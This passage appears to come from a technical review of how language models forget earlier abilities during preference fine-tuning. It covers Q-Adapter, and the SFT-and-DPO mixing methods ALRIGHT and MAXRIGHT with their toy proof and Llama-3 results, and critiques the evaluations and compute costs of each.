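Q-Adapter still forgot some of the old model's abilities, despite its frozen model. Its MathQA score fell by 4.7 points, well beyond sampling error, and the training data contained no such questions. Even so, it kept far more of those abilities than DPO and learned harmlessness slightly better. Its lead over PPO is much smaller, except on the GSM8K subset, where PPO's near-zero score may come from the format of its answers. PPO doesn't use a frozen model to generate its answers, so freezing can't be the only way to avoid a collapse like DPO's.

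The published version by Li and colleagues reports the same overall conclusion for Llama 3.1. It also compares Q-Adapter with training under a KL penalty, and finds that forgetting with the penalty got worse as training went on. This is consistent with the idea that the penalty protects mainly what the training data cover. A more direct test of Q-Adapter would measure how much $\hat Q$ varies between tokens on unrelated prompts. If it is nearly constant, Q-Adapter preserves the old model's behaviour on those prompts.

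The weight $\alpha_0$ controls the balance between keeping the old preference and learning the new one. In the preprint, Li and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on the harmlessness data and scored the results with separate reward models. The highest value gave the best helpfulness and the worst harmlessness, while the three lower values all did well on harmlessness. They conclude that the weight is easy to tune, but the developer still has to give up some of the new preference to keep more of the old one.

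Q-Adapter roughly doubles the computation needed for every answer, because generating each token takes two passes through the model, one for $\log\pi_1$ and one for $\hat Q$. With DPO, a developer can merge a LoRA update into the original weights, so the customised model runs at its normal speed. Running Q-Adapter's two passes at the same time requires a second copy of the model in memory. Li and colleagues suggest that further adapters could support further rounds of customisation, but they tested only one round, and each new adapter would presumably need its own pass.

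### Mixing SFT and DPO instead of running them in order

A developer who has both good answers and preference pairs for a domain usually trains on one dataset and then on the other. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue that the second stage gradually erases what the model learned in the first. They judge a model by a weighted sum of its DPO and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) losses, $\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}+(1-\lambda)f_{\text{SFT}}$, and compare that sum with the lowest value any model could reach.

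Their theorem assumes a simplified model in which each response's score is a linear function of the parameters and the response's features are bounded, so both losses are convex. Training consists of $T$ steps of DPO followed by $T$ steps of SFT. Under these assumptions, for some datasets the final model stays worse than the best compromise by at least a constant amount, however large $T$ is.

The proof needs only a model with one parameter $\theta$, one preference pair and one SFT example. The two losses are

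$$f_{\text{DPO}}=\log\big(1+e^{5+\theta/2}\big),\qquad f_{\text{SFT}}=\log\big(1+e^{-\theta/2}\big)$$

Lowering $\theta$ always reduces the DPO loss, and raising it always reduces the SFT loss. With the two losses weighted equally, the best compromise is $\theta=-5$, where both are 2.58. A long enough SFT stage brings $\theta$ to at least 0. At $\theta=0$, the SFT loss has dropped to 0.69 but the DPO loss has risen to 5.01, so their average is 0.27 above its minimum.

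The paper's summary suggests a stronger result than the proof, which shows only that sequential training can fail on conflicting data. Fernando and colleagues compared their two real datasets and found some inconsistency, but it was less clear than in the proof. When Bhandari and colleagues ran two rounds of DPO, the second round undid part of the first for some pairs of preferences but not for others.

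The theorem is also limited to SFT on an already aligned model, which reverses the usual order of SFT followed by DPO. A similar example probably exists for the usual order, because DPO can also change the model without limit when its preference labels never disagree, but the paper tests that order only by experiment.

Fernando and colleagues propose two ways to train on both datasets at once:

- ALRIGHT chooses at random before each step. With probability $\lambda$ it takes a DPO step, and otherwise an SFT step.
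- MAXRIGHT compares $\lambda(f_{\text{DPO}}-f^*_{\text{DPO}})$ with $(1-\lambda)(f_{\text{SFT}}-f^*_{\text{SFT}})$ and takes a step on whichever is larger. Here $f^*$ is the lowest loss that training on that dataset alone can reach. To save time, it compares both losses only every ten steps or so.

In the simplified model, ALRIGHT's distance from the best compromise provably shrinks at least as fast as $\log T/\sqrt T$, up to a constant. The direct alternative, Mix, computes both losses at every step. With Llama-3 8B, Mix took up to 58% longer than sequential training, while ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT added little time. That comparison leaves out the two extra training runs MAXRIGHT needs to find the two values of $f^*$, though a developer can reuse those values for other choices of $\lambda$.

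The main experiment trained the raw Llama-3 8B model with LoRA on 24,000 SFT examples and 6,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF. Sequential training ran SFT and then DPO, for four passes in total. GPT-4-turbo compared the models' answers with the chosen responses in the HH-RLHF test data. Each cell gives MMLU accuracy, then the win rate.

| Method | More weight on SFT | Equal weight | More weight on DPO |
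|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.2 / 57.2 | 72.8 / 65.6 | 72.7 / 59.4 |
| Mix | 73.5 / 81.9 | 73.4 / 84.2 | 72.3 / 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 / 88.3 | 72.7 / 85.8 | 75.5 / 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 / 86.6 | 73.4 / 86.1 | 74.2 / 83.8 |

The effect on MMLU is small and uneven. ALRIGHT scores slightly lower than sequential training at equal weights, and MAXRIGHT scores lower when SFT has more weight, although the paper describes both as consistently better. The scores are also oddly high, given that Li and colleagues measured only 67.7 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer model with full assistant training. The two groups must have scored the test differently.

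The win rates differ by 18 to 31 points, far too much to be chance. Sequential training did worst on prompts from the dataset it trained on last, so a simple trade of first-stage learning for second-stage learning doesn't explain the gap. Judging by the printed answers, DPO had probably damaged the full, orderly style that the SFT data taught, and GPT-4-turbo rates that style highly. Asked what goes into a tackle box, the sequential model replies in fragments and includes a gummy bear, while the jointly trained models list hooks, lures and sinkers.

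GPT-4-turbo may favour long answers too much. In another printed example, an ALRIGHT model gives a very long answer to a question about keeping coffee grounds fresh. It recommends grinding beans just before brewing, but then suggests buying ground coffee instead of whole beans. GPT-4-turbo still rated this answer above the short one in the dataset. The comparison also favours joint training because the joint runs had a rule for stopping early, while the sequential runs always used all their passes. Stopping the DPO stage earlier might have prevented much of the damage.

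In CapTrack, by contrast, DPO repaired some of the damage from SFT. CapTrack used different data, different learning rates and apparently a different choice of reference model, so it isn't clear which of these made the second stage safer.

When a developer customises a finished assistant, joint training can protect only what the developer has data for, and the assistant's original training data are rarely public. Mixing in SFT steps on new answers would help the model learn those answers but would not protect its older abilities. SFT on the assistant's own saved answers to general prompts would come closer to protecting them. This would apply BAPO's idea to prompts outside the new domain.

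### Cheaper ways to get the same result

The comparisons of BAPO and Q-Adapter above test each method against a single DPO setting, so a better-tuned DPO run might have done as well. Kim and colleagues removed much of the forgetting in their DPO runs by training on fewer pairs, although the models usually learned somewhat less. DPOP and an SFT term are easy to add to a DPO run because they need no extra responses and don't slow down the finished model. The extra work is harder to justify for BAPO, which needs a third response for every pair, and Q-Adapter, which needs a second pass for every token.

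As in the comparison with SFT, a fair test would try several settings of each method and compare models that have learned the preference equally well, judged here by their written answers. Phi-3-mini forgot so little under plain DPO that there was little forgetting for any method to prevent. Llama 3.1 forgot much more on the same DSP data, so it would be a much better model for testing whether the methods differ.
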